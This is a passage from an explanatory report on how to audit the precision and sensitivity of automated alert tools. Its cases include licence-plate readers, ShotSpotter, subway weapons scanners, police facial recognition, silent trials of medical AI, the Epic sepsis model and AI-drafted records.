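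Much of the coverage blamed Flock, partly because the department let its agreement with the company expire the day after the audit's date. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* pointed out that the finding concerned several vendors and shouldn't be blamed on Flock alone. In fact, all 161 alerts came from Axon cameras. Flock's cameras would raise the same false alert if they checked the same out-of-date entry, so changing vendor wouldn't fix the problem.

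It is also uncertain how many of the 161 drivers police pulled over. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* and 404 Media both reported that police stopped all of them. The Los Angeles inspector general wrote only that later investigation showed the cars weren't stolen, which could include a check on a parked car. The audit reports that officers used high-risk tactics, which generally means drawn guns and a call for backup, in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. It has no such figure for the 161 drivers. The auditors watched body camera video only for the arrests, so they know most about the alerts that succeeded.

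### Misread plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, a city in northern California, found a different fault in their Flock cameras, which had misread the plate in most alerts about stolen cars or cars linked to felonies. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) reports that Business Insider obtained police records analysing the cameras' alerts in 2023 and 2024. The Roseville Police Department has since published the counts itself. Of 1,427 such alerts, 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches.

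Whenever an alert arrives, a dispatcher compares the photograph of the plate with the entry on the hot list. This made it easy to establish, for every alert, at least whether the software had read the plate correctly. It had misread the plate in 71% of alerts.

As Red Banyan's invented numbers showed, this doesn't mean that the cameras misread 71% of plates. Roseville hasn't published how many plates the cameras read, but suppose it was 50,000 a day, or about 36.5 million over the two years. The cameras would then have raised one false alert for every 36,000 plates and one correct alert for every 88,000. Even if the software misread 7% of plates, only about one misread in 2,500 would have matched a wanted plate.

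The misreads weren't spread evenly over drivers either. TechSpot reports that the software read a 9 as an 8 on one resident's plate at least six times, each time matching it to a wanted car. Dispatchers had to check every alert, but they all involved the same innocent driver. An auditor should therefore count alerts to measure the workload and plates to measure how many people the errors affect. Roseville has published only the number of alerts.

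Flock didn't dispute the figures, but said Roseville's installation was unusual. The city wanted pictures of only the backs of cars, to avoid photographing faces, and its older cameras stood higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. That could well explain many of the blurred plates. But Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* objects that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, so it could have replaced or moved the cameras. Flock could easily test its explanation by putting new cameras at the recommended height at a few of the same sites and counting the misread alerts. Another city with a standard installation could also repeat Roseville's analysis. Without such a comparison, the 71% figure is reliable for Roseville but a poor basis for estimates elsewhere.

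The Roseville Police Department responded that none of the 1,011 misreads had led to a stop or an arrest. After checking the photograph, a dispatcher has to call the agency that listed the car and confirm that the car is still wanted. An officer must then find the car, read the plate by eye and repeat it to the dispatcher before stopping anyone. The department added that the 71% applies only to alerts, and that officers mostly use the cameras to search for cars after a crime. That is true, but an officer searching for the real number won't find a picture whose plate was misread, and nobody has reported how often this happens.

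The checks seem to have worked, and they were manageable in Roseville, where the 1,011 false alerts came to about 1.4 a day. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that Oakland's cameras raised more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025. That is about 3,000 a day, and police there left some of the stolen car alerts switched off because there were too many. A department with that many alerts can't call another agency about every one, and could audit them only by sampling.

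Roseville and Los Angeles looked for different errors. The Los Angeles findings include no count of misreads, although officers there can mark an alert as incorrect. Roseville counted 416 alerts as correct because the plate was the one on the list, but some of those cars may already have been returned to their owners. If so, fewer than 29% of Roseville's alerts pointed to a car that police still had reason to look for. To measure precision fully, a city would have to check both the photograph and the record for every alert.

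### Gunshot alerts that police can't confirm

ShotSpotter, a system sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. Software flags sounds that resemble gunshots and calculates where they came from. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. Officers go to the location and look for shell casings, witnesses or victims.

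The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) followed 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers' reports showed evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts, which is the figure given in the summary. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%.

The choice between these figures may depend on duplicates. The city's database marked 8,379 ShotSpotter records as duplicates. The inspector general kept most of them, partly because some were linked to useful records of police stops and partly because officers had to respond to each one. Nearly the same number of alerts, 8,346, had no outcome. The inspector general doesn't connect the two numbers, but a dispatcher might naturally close a duplicate without entering a result. If the two groups are largely the same records, 10.9%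 is the better estimate for separate incidents.

About nine in ten alerts led to no documented gun crime. Police recorded stops after 1,056 alerts, questioning 1,740 people, and recovered guns after 152 of those alerts. The inspector general concluded that responses to ShotSpotter alerts rarely produce evidence of gun crime. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the office as saying that the police department's record-keeping practices were "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology.

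SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that failing to find evidence doesn't mean there was no gunfire. A gunman may pick up the casings, witnesses may refuse to talk, and officers may arrive late or have little time to search. This is a good objection to reading the Chicago figures as a 90% rate of false alerts. But the company also says, citing the analytics firm Edgeworth, that its false positive rate is 0.5% across all its customers, and it doesn't explain there how anyone determined which alerts weren't caused by gunfire. If the figure relies on customer complaints, it has the same weakness as Flock's figure of nine inaccurate alerts in a million.

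New York has better data on this question because its police sort alerts into three groups. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives the results for June 2023:

- Officers confirmed a shooting for 122 of the 940 alerts, or 13%.
- They found 47 alerts, or 5%, to be unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers.
- They could not confirm the other 771, or 82%, either way.

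The 5% is ten times SoundThinking's figure, and it includes only the alerts that officers could positively rule out. The share of alerts confirmed as shootings ranged from 8% to 20% over the eight months the auditors examined.

People on both sides have counted the unconfirmed alerts as if they knew what the sounds were. New York City Comptroller Brad Lander said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that false positives sent police to backfiring cars and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. That figure adds the 5% to all of the unconfirmed 82%. SoundThinking makes the opposite assumption when it treats an alert itself as digital evidence that somebody fired a gun.

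Emergency calls help somewhat in judging between them. Someone also called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. New York police accept a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, so presumably nobody called about the other 818 alerts. If so, residents reported fewer than one alert in ten. Either New Yorkers rarely call the police about gunfire, or many of the alerts weren't gunfire.

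The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a 2016 study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac that seems to support the first explanation. They found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, D.C. led to a 911 call. But they used ShotSpotter data, and if they counted incidents by its alerts, the finding can't be used to defend the alerts. Any alerts set off by fireworks would make residents look more reluctant to report gunfire than they are.

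The 911 records also contain the best evidence in favour of the system. Nobody had called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so without ShotSpotter the police would have learned of them later, or perhaps not at all. The city has to judge whether 33 such cases in a month justify using the system. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June on the 818 alerts they couldn't confirm or found to be false, and twice that if they went in pairs.

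Answering alerts won't teach officers much about the precision of the system, because an empty street looks the same after a firecracker as it does after a gunman has picked up the casings and left. SoundThinking argues that officers would soon stop trusting the system if it kept sending them to calls where they found nothing, but this assumes they can recognise a false alert.

The New York police objected to the auditors' measure too, saying that later investigation might confirm more of the alerts, but they don't track whether it does. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024), a reply to the audit, opens with a 50% rise in shootings during one week of that June. A rise in shootings gives the police a reason to want a good detector, but it isn't evidence of whether this one is good. The police could have found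 out much earlier, since Brooklyn Defenders obtained the alert data and found that the department had been tracking outcomes since 2015.

### A contract that rewards false alerts

New York's contract with the company contains a performance target of 90%, which ShotSpotter met in most of the city. The New York City Comptroller sets out the formula:

score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

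The score resembles sensitivity, but its numerator includes all alerts, not only the correct ones, so a false alert raises it as much as a correct one. In Manhattan in February 2022, the system's worst month there that year, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five. The score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If the company had sent another 165 alerts about slammed doors, the score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90%, and the company would have met its target without detecting one more shooting.

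A fairer calculation would count only confirmed shootings in the numerator, because the 30 shootings that the system failed to report were all confirmed. The auditors don't give that number for February 2022. If a fifth of the 105 alerts were confirmed, which is the highest share in any month they sampled, ShotSpotter reported 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%, compared with 78% when unconfirmed alerts count as successes. The 41% is a rough estimate for a bad month, and the system did better in other boroughs.

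The auditors also tested the claim that ShotSpotter gets police to shootings faster. In June 2023, officers reached its alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner, on average, than they reached outdoor shootings reported to 911. The gap was about five minutes in publicly available data, but those data included emergency calls about robberies and other crimes. The police replied that the real gain is larger because people hesitate before they call. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the delay.

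A later audit in Pennsylvania had a similar result. According to TribLive, the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that police responded more quickly with ShotSpotter but that it had not led to a surge in arrests or a significant fall in gun-related incidents. SoundThinking hosts the report on its website.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

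An alert from a weapons scanner is much easier to check than one from a microphone, because an officer can search the person on the spot. In 2024, New York police tried scanners made by Evolv at subway stations. The department reported 118 false alerts in about 2,750 scans (4.29%), and officers found 12 knives and no guns.

Like the facial recognition figures, the published rate is calculated per scan. If each knife set off a separate alert, 12 of 130 alerts were correct, a precision of 9%. The precision for guns was zero. The rate per scan still matters in a subway because it determines how many innocent people officers have to search. At an entrance with 10,000 passengers a day, a rate of 4.29% would mean more than 400 needless searches a day.

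It is harder to tell why the scanners found no guns. They may have missed some, or people with guns may have seen the scanners and used another entrance. Most likely there were very few guns to find. If one passenger in 5,000 carried a gun, it would be more likely than not that none of the 2,750 people scanned had one. The trial was therefore far too small to show whether the scanners could find a gun, although it was large enough to show that false alerts would be common.

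### How much the unresolved alerts matter

When an auditor can't tell whether some alerts were correct, they should report precision as a range. The low end counts all of those alerts as wrong, and the high end counts them all as correct.

| | Total | Found correct | Found wrong | Unresolved | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, distinct plates | 5,911 | 337 | 161 | 5,413 | 6% to 97% |
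| Roseville, plate alerts | 1,427 | 416 | 1,011 | 0 | 29% |
| New York, gunshot alerts in June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 47 | 771 | 13% to 95% |
| New York, subway scanner alerts | 130 | 12 | 118 | 0 | 9% |

"Correct" means a recovered car in Los Angeles, a correctly read plate in Roseville, a confirmed shooting for the gunshot alerts, and a knife for the subway alerts. Also counting the Los Angeles arrests and stolen plates would raise the bottom of the range only to about 7%.

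The subway trial gives a definite answer from 130 alerts because their outcomes are known, while the Los Angeles audit, with over 50,000, leaves almost every possibility open. The auditors could narrow that range with little work by drawing 200 of the unresolved plates at random and checking whether each car was still missing on the day of the alert. This would estimate the share of out-of-date entries to within about seven percentage points. They would need either a history of changes to the hot lists or the theft reports. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General instead recommended a standard way to document the stops that follow alerts, which would improve future audits but still leave out alerts that officers ignore.

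Sampling the gunshot alerts later would help less, because the casings and witnesses would be gone. The police would have to decide in advance to investigate a random selection of alerts more thoroughly, for instance by collecting security video from the surrounding streets.

Audited tools are also an unusual group, because a city with few problems has less reason to count them. Roseville's police had complained to Flock for years before their figures became public, and the Los Angeles review followed public concern about plate readers. Applying Roseville's 71% to the whole country would repeat Flock's mistake of applying the results of 123 agencies to all its customers.

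Even a complete audit doesn't show what difference the correct alerts made. The Los Angeles audit has no figure for how many of the 337 stolen cars police would have found without the alerts.

The 1,427 alerts also don't include cars that the cameras missed. Roseville's emails mention repeated missed reads as well as misreads, and a Flock product manager told the police that the company was working on a way to detect missed cars automatically.

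## Finding what a tool missed

Essex Police, in England, publishes figures each time it uses live facial recognition, covering the faces seen, the size of the watchlist, the alerts, the incorrect alerts and the arrests. The figures don't include wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert, because the software can't distinguish them from other passers-by. Roseville's plate alerts also provide no count of the plates the system missed.

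Essex Police's policy defines the missing measure, sensitivity, which it calls the true recognition rate. The log gives the number of correct alerts, but calculating the rate also requires the number of times people on the watchlist walked past.

Essex Police resumed using its facial recognition cameras in 2026 after a pause. Over the next 22 deployments it scanned 353,000 faces and got 173 alerts, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Two tests of the force's software put its sensitivity at 89% and 51%. The log would look the same at either rate, but people on the watchlist would have walked past undetected about 21 times at the first and about 168 times at the second.

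To count a tool's misses, evaluators have to find out the truth about cases it didn't flag. They can plant known cases, run the tool alongside normal work without showing staff its results, wait for later records, or check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

### Volunteers planted in a crowd

For both estimates of sensitivity, testers put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist, sent the volunteers past the cameras and counted how many the software recognised.

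The Metropolitan Police cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which collected its data on real streets for the Met and South Wales Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). In the summer of 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets mixed with the public during five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each wore a numbered badge, and staff scanned its barcode each time the wearer passed the cameras. The testers therefore knew exactly who had walked by in each of 3,988 passes.

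The National Physical Laboratory kept the video, so it could test other software on the same crowds. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the results for the program that Essex uses. The testers ran the video once with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, to count misses, and once without them, to count false alerts. They repeated the calculation for several values of the threshold, the similarity score above which the software raises an alert.

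| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate, watchlist of 18,000 | False positive rate, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 catches another seven in every 100 wanted people who pass, but multiplies the false positives by about 24.

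The false positive rates are less precise than they look. The testers used a watchlist of about 180,000 police photographs and divided the results by ten and by 100 to estimate the rates for shorter lists. At a threshold of 55, they had only seven false alerts, involving three people.

The sensitivity figure is better supported, but the test conditions favoured the software. The watchlist photographs were good portraits taken on the same day as the walks. The weather was bright, and the testers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones. Even so, sensitivity varied from 84% on one day to 93% on another. In real use, a wanted person may have changed since the police photograph was taken, or may be hiding their face.

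University of Cambridge researchers ran the other test for Essex Police, using the force's own vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors walked past cameras the police were using at the time. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

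The gap between 89% and 51% is much larger than the differences between thresholds in the table. The laboratory ran the software on stored video from another police operation, whereas the Cambridge test covered the whole system as Essex had set it up, including the cameras and their positions. Any of these differences could have caused the extra misses. The Cambridge figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether the Essex vans are worth their cost, though it comes from a single town.

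Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's account of the two studies, concludes that both show the software performing "at a high level". That description is generous, since the system missed half the people it was meant to find. The force kept its threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He calculated from the laboratory's data that lowering the threshold to 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise the share of false alarms by 0.23%.

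The 0.23% must refer to the watchlist of 180,000, because even the total false positive rate is well below that at the smaller sizes. Essex's lists hold roughly 2,300 photographs, so its false positives would rise by only about one per 34,000 faces. Over the 353,000 faces scanned since the restart, there would have been about ten more false alerts and three to six more correct ones. Taylor's advice therefore still looks reasonable. The estimate of ten may be too high, because the same calculation gives about eight false alerts at the current threshold and Essex recorded none.

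Planted cases can also show whether a tool misses some groups more than others. In the Cambridge test, the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. In the laboratory's test, it recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and was partly because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results. If the Cambridge finding holds generally, the system is more likely to miss a white person on the watchlist than a Black person.

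### Silent trials

Hospitals can't easily plant sick patients to test a tool, but they can run it on real patients and hide its output from the staff. This is called a silent trial, or shadow mode. Doctors diagnose and treat everyone as usual, while a separate team records the tool's output.

Hiding the tool's output from doctors protects patients from a bad tool and removes one source of verification bias, because the output can't influence which patients doctors test. But this kind of trial only provides the tool's output, so someone still has to find out which patients were ill.

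Many published trials are weak on this point. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) identified 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that met its definition of a silent trial. Nearly all reported technical measures such as precision, sensitivity and AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen target higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Far fewer trials reported checking the tool's output against the truth in the clinic where it ran, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked.

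The accuracy of a sensitivity figure depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for real cases. If a hospital checks only the diagnoses its doctors recorded, it will score the tool as correct for any patient whose condition both the doctors and the tool missed.

The review also found relatively little about how staff would use the tools, or about consulting the people affected. It found no formal guidelines for silent trials, and the studies didn't even use the same name for such trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, said that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful and others reported "the bare minimum". Her colleague Melissa McCradden wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool. McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international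 group that is writing guidance for these trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's case for evaluating each tool where a hospital intends to use it.

In Toronto, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (*The silent trial*, 2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts whether a blockage will need surgery. On a held-back part of the original data, its AUC was 0.90 and its sensitivity was 92%. The team then ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, and the AUC fell to 0.50.

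Sensitivity, meanwhile, rose to 100% because the model flagged all 523 kidneys, including the 387 that didn't need surgery as well as the 136 that did. Checking only for missed cases would not have revealed those 387 false alarms.

The model did worse on the new images mainly because of their file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and when Kwong and colleagues saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC recovered to 0.85. They had first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more often had the blockage on the right, but adjusting the model for age and side hardly helped.

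The team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, because a fix that works on the data that exposed the fault may not work on other data. The version that also used age and kidney side had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 46%. It missed about two of the 75 kidneys that needed surgery and wrongly flagged about 290 others, for a precision of roughly 20%. In these trials, a kidney counted as needing surgery if surgeons operated on it. Doctors follow such infants for years, so a few of the other kidneys may have needed an operation later.

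### Waiting for later records

Many misses come to light over time without a planned test. A patient whose X-ray the tool did not flag may appear in a cancer registry six months later. Breast screening programmes similarly count cancers found between screenings. An evaluator can take the people who turned out to be ill and run the tool on their old scans.

Greater Manchester's hospitals combined this with a silent trial. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose which of the 124 findings the Annalise program can report should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. A two-month silent run on 13,802 X-rays was too short to show which patients had cancer, so they used the regional cancer registry to find 1,282 people diagnosed with lung cancer who had been X-rayed in the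 six months before diagnosis.

With the combination of findings that Bramley and colleagues preferred, the program flagged 1,229 of the 1,282, a sensitivity of 95.9%. It also flagged 21.6% of the X-rays in the silent run. They assumed that 1% of the patients in that run had a detectable cancer instead of checking them all. This gave a false positive rate of about 21% and a precision of 4.4%, or one cancer for every 23 flagged X-rays. Varying the assumed base rate between 0.5% and 2% hardly changed the false positive rate, but by Bayes' formula it would change the precision a lot.

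The 95.9% applies to a favourable group of cancers, because the study included only patients whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality that needed following up. It left out cancers the radiologist hadn't seen, on the grounds that moving such an X-ray up the queue wouldn't help if the radiologist found nothing on it. That makes sense for a tool that only sorts the queue, but the figure doesn't measure how often the program would catch a cancer that a doctor overlooked, which many buyers hope it will do. Bramley and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of lung cancers can't be seen on a chest X-ray. If 20% can't be seen and the program flagged none of those, its sensitivity for all lung cancers would be about 77%.

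Old records are especially useful for checking a tool that advises against a test, because once doctors follow its advice, there is no test result to show what it missed. Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, plan to check a model that predicts which emergency patients will have bacteria in their blood. If the model puts the chance below 5%, it advises doctors not to take a blood culture, the test that would show whether the prediction was right.

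The researchers will therefore run the model on patients who came to a Dutch hospital between 2018 and mid-2023, when doctors ordered cultures without its help. They will exclude contaminated samples and patients for whom nobody would use the model, then count as a miss any positive culture that the model would have advised against. Two doctors will grade each miss for its likely effect on antibiotics, further tests and the patient's recovery. The work should be manageable because the team expects to review about 0.6% of cases, based on about 11% of cultures being positive and a sensitivity above 95%.

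Grading the misses matters because sensitivity counts them all equally, even though some are more harmful than others. A patient who was already on the right antibiotic might have lost nothing, while another might have gone home with a dangerous infection. The doctors will still have to guess what would have happened without the culture, so the protocol can identify worrying cases but can't measure how much harm the model would cause.

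### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known search for missed cases examined a model that many American hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, included the model in its software. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They identified which of 38,455 recorded hospital stays involved a patient developing sepsis and compared those stays with the model's scores, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

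Their counts fill in the whole four-outcome table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 460 cases, so the model did better than chance.

The bottom row shows that sepsis occurred in 5.4% of the stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert was hardly any reassurance. The alerts weren't much help to doctors either. Only 183 of the 843 correct ones were for patients who didn't get antibiotics in time, the patients for whom a warning could have made the most difference.

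The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic's information sheet had given at least 0.76. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a case of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

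How a study defines sepsis can change how accurate a tool appears. Hospitals bill for sepsis when staff have recognised it. If staff miss a case, there may be no billing code, and a tool that also missed it is counted as correct for not alerting. The definition can also change when sepsis is considered to have begun, and therefore whether an alert came before or after onset. Anyone comparing the sensitivity of two sepsis tools needs to know how each study defined a case.

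Epic has since revised the model, so the 33% sensitivity applies to the older version. A hospital using a later version would need new counts. The method is easy to repeat because it requires only the model's stored scores and a definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on them.

### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

If no later record will show which cases the tool missed, people can carefully check a random sample of the unflagged cases and use the share of misses in it to estimate the total.

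Suppose a tool has produced 300 alerts that somebody confirmed as correct, and has left 100,000 cases unflagged. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of those and find two misses. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Two misses in 1,000 is a rate of 0.2%.
2. Applied to 100,000 cases, that suggests 200 misses.
3. The estimated number of real cases is 300 + 200 = 500.
4. The estimated sensitivity is 300 ÷ 500 = 60%.

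A different random 1,000 might easily have contained no misses, or five. The standard 95% confidence interval for two misses in 1,000 runs from about 0.024% to 0.72%, or between 24 and 720 misses among the 100,000. The tool's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 29% (300 ÷ 1,020) to 93% (300 ÷ 324), so the buyer still can't tell from 1,000 careful checks whether the tool is very good or poor.

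A random sample with no misses doesn't rule out many misses among the cases that weren't sampled. The rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% range for the miss rate at 3 divided by the sample size, because if the true rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is about 5%. For a sample of 1,000, the upper end is 0.3%, or 300 misses in 100,000 cases. If the tool found about 300 true cases, the reviewers can conclude only that its sensitivity is probably at least 50%. To show that it is at least 90%, they would need to rule out more than 33 misses, which takes a sample of about 9,000 with no misses.

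Reviewers can find more misses with the same number of checks by using the tool's scores to choose cases. In the example, they might check 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases and 500 of the other 95,000. Each miss found in the first group would then count as ten in the estimate of total misses, and each in the second as 190. If most misses score just below the threshold, this method finds many more of them than checking 1,000 unflagged cases at random. But a tool can also give very low scores to cases it should have flagged, so reviewers still need to check the low-scoring group, where a single miss greatly changes the estimate.

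Reviewers' mistakes matter too. If they wrongly call two in every 1,000 healthy cases a miss, they will report two misses per 1,000 from a tool that had none. A second person should check every apparent miss. It also helps to mix flagged and unflagged cases so that reviewers don't know which is which, since people search less hard when they expect to find nothing.

Sampling works best for cases that leave a lasting record, such as scans. It can also uncover omissions in AI-written notes if somebody has kept the recording. It works poorly for street cameras. Essex deletes the facial data of anyone who doesn't set off an alert, and a reviewer would have to compare every sampled face with more than 2,000 photographs. Misses were also rare, at about one in 2,100 unflagged faces if the Cambridge figure is right, or about one in 17,000 if the laboratory's is. Planting 188 actors took far less work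 than such a review would.

### Accuracy that drifts after launch

All these methods measure a tool over one period, and its accuracy can change afterwards even if nobody touches the software. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as older patients or a new scanner.
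- Label shift is a change in how common the target is, as when flu season arrives.
- Concept drift is a change in what the inputs mean, for example because new guidelines alter which patients doctors treat for a disease.

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because nobody has to know which patients were ill. A hospital can compare this month's inputs with those from before the launch, using a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. Such a test could have caught Toronto's change of image format within days. But it can flag a change that does no harm, and it can't detect concept drift, in which the inputs look the same.

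Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend a second test that checks performance itself. The hospital decides in advance the largest drop in performance it will tolerate, τ. If M₀ is the tool's performance before launch and M₁ is its performance now, the test assumes that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. The hospital sets the threshold for "very unlikely", which determines the rate of false alarms.

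In an invented example, a tool had a sensitivity of 90% at launch, and the hospital will tolerate a drop to 85%. Staff collect 200 patients who turned out to have the disease and count how many the tool missed. If the sensitivity is exactly 85%, they should expect 30 misses, and chance alone would produce 40 or more only about 3% of the time. So they set an alarm at 40 misses. If sensitivity has fallen to 75%, the alarm will go off about 96% of the time. If it has fallen to 80%, the alarm will go off only about half the time, and the hospital would need more patients to detect the drop reliably.

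Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 3% false alarm rate and a hospital tests a new group of 200 patients each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is roughly one in three. A hospital that also tests men, women and each age group separately will get many more false alarms, but it has good reason to do so because a stable average can hide a decline in one group. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across repeated tests.

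Finding the 200 patients is harder. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital must determine whether each of about 10,000 patients has it to find the 200. These 10,000 must include patients the tool didn't flag, to avoid verification bias.

Few organisations seem to do any of this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of four databases up to February 2026, which found 18 studies of how medical AI performs or is overseen after development. Only some of those monitored a tool in live use, and they came mostly from radiology and from rich countries. Hospitals may do more monitoring than this suggests, since the search left out hospitals' and vendors' internal reports.

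### The claim that 53% of AI failures are silent

So few organisations look for misses that it would be useful to know what share of all AI failures go unnoticed. Bajaj classes 53% of verifiable public incidents as silent, but those incidents are a small and unusual collection of cases, so the figure can't be taken as the share for all AI failures.

Bajaj gathered 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press, and judged 19 of them (53%) silent. They range from a lawyer's brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT to Britain's Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of more than 700 people. Bajaj made up another 14 incidents from patterns seen in companies, and rightly left them out of the 53%.

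A second engineer independently classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but this check covered only the type of failure, such as a fault in the infrastructure or a breach of safety rules. Bajaj alone judged whether each incident was silent. One type, failures of the measuring system itself, counted as silent by definition. Without those five incidents, the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

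The 53% is a share of incidents that became public and left enough documents to study, so even with perfect labels it wouldn't be the rate of silent failure in use. Bajaj acknowledges that these incidents are mostly severe. Small failures that set off an alarm and that staff fixed within minutes rarely reach a court or a newspaper, and leaving them out would make the silent share too high. The collection also omits silent failures that nobody has discovered, as Wu's list does, which would make the share too low. Bajaj notes that none of the four infrastructure failures was silent, as one would expect, and argues from this that the sources didn't distort the result. That is some evidence that the labels are sensible, but it doesn't help estimate how many failures of any type never became public.

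## Checking AI-written records against their sources

An AI tool that drafts clinic notes or police reports raises no alerts for an auditor to follow up, so somebody has to compare its text with the source recording or document. Few organisations could check every record, but they can estimate the error rate from a random sample, as they can for unflagged cases.

### How to run the comparison

An evaluator should do five things:

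1. Save a random sample of drafts before users edit them. An edited record is the combined work of the tool and the user, so it can't show how often the tool goes wrong. Grading the edited version as well gives the share of errors that users caught.
2. Have two graders compare each draft with its source, without seeing each other's results.
3. Count inventions and omissions separately. To find inventions, a grader checks each statement in the draft against the source. To find omissions, the grader has to list what the record ought to contain, ideally before reading the draft.
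4. Grade each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.
5. Report the share of documents that contain an error as well as the rate per sentence.

When two graders work separately, their results can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 20 of these are the same. The second grader found two-thirds of the first one's errors, so the 24 are probably about two-thirds of all the errors, which makes about 36 in total. Together the graders found 34, so they both missed about two. This estimate tends to be too low, because errors that are hard for one grader to spot are usually hard for the other.

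Graders can disagree about quality even when they have the recording. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* tested an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. Two experts scored each note from 97 recorded visits. They agreed closely in three specialties but only moderately on several criteria in paediatrics and cardiology.

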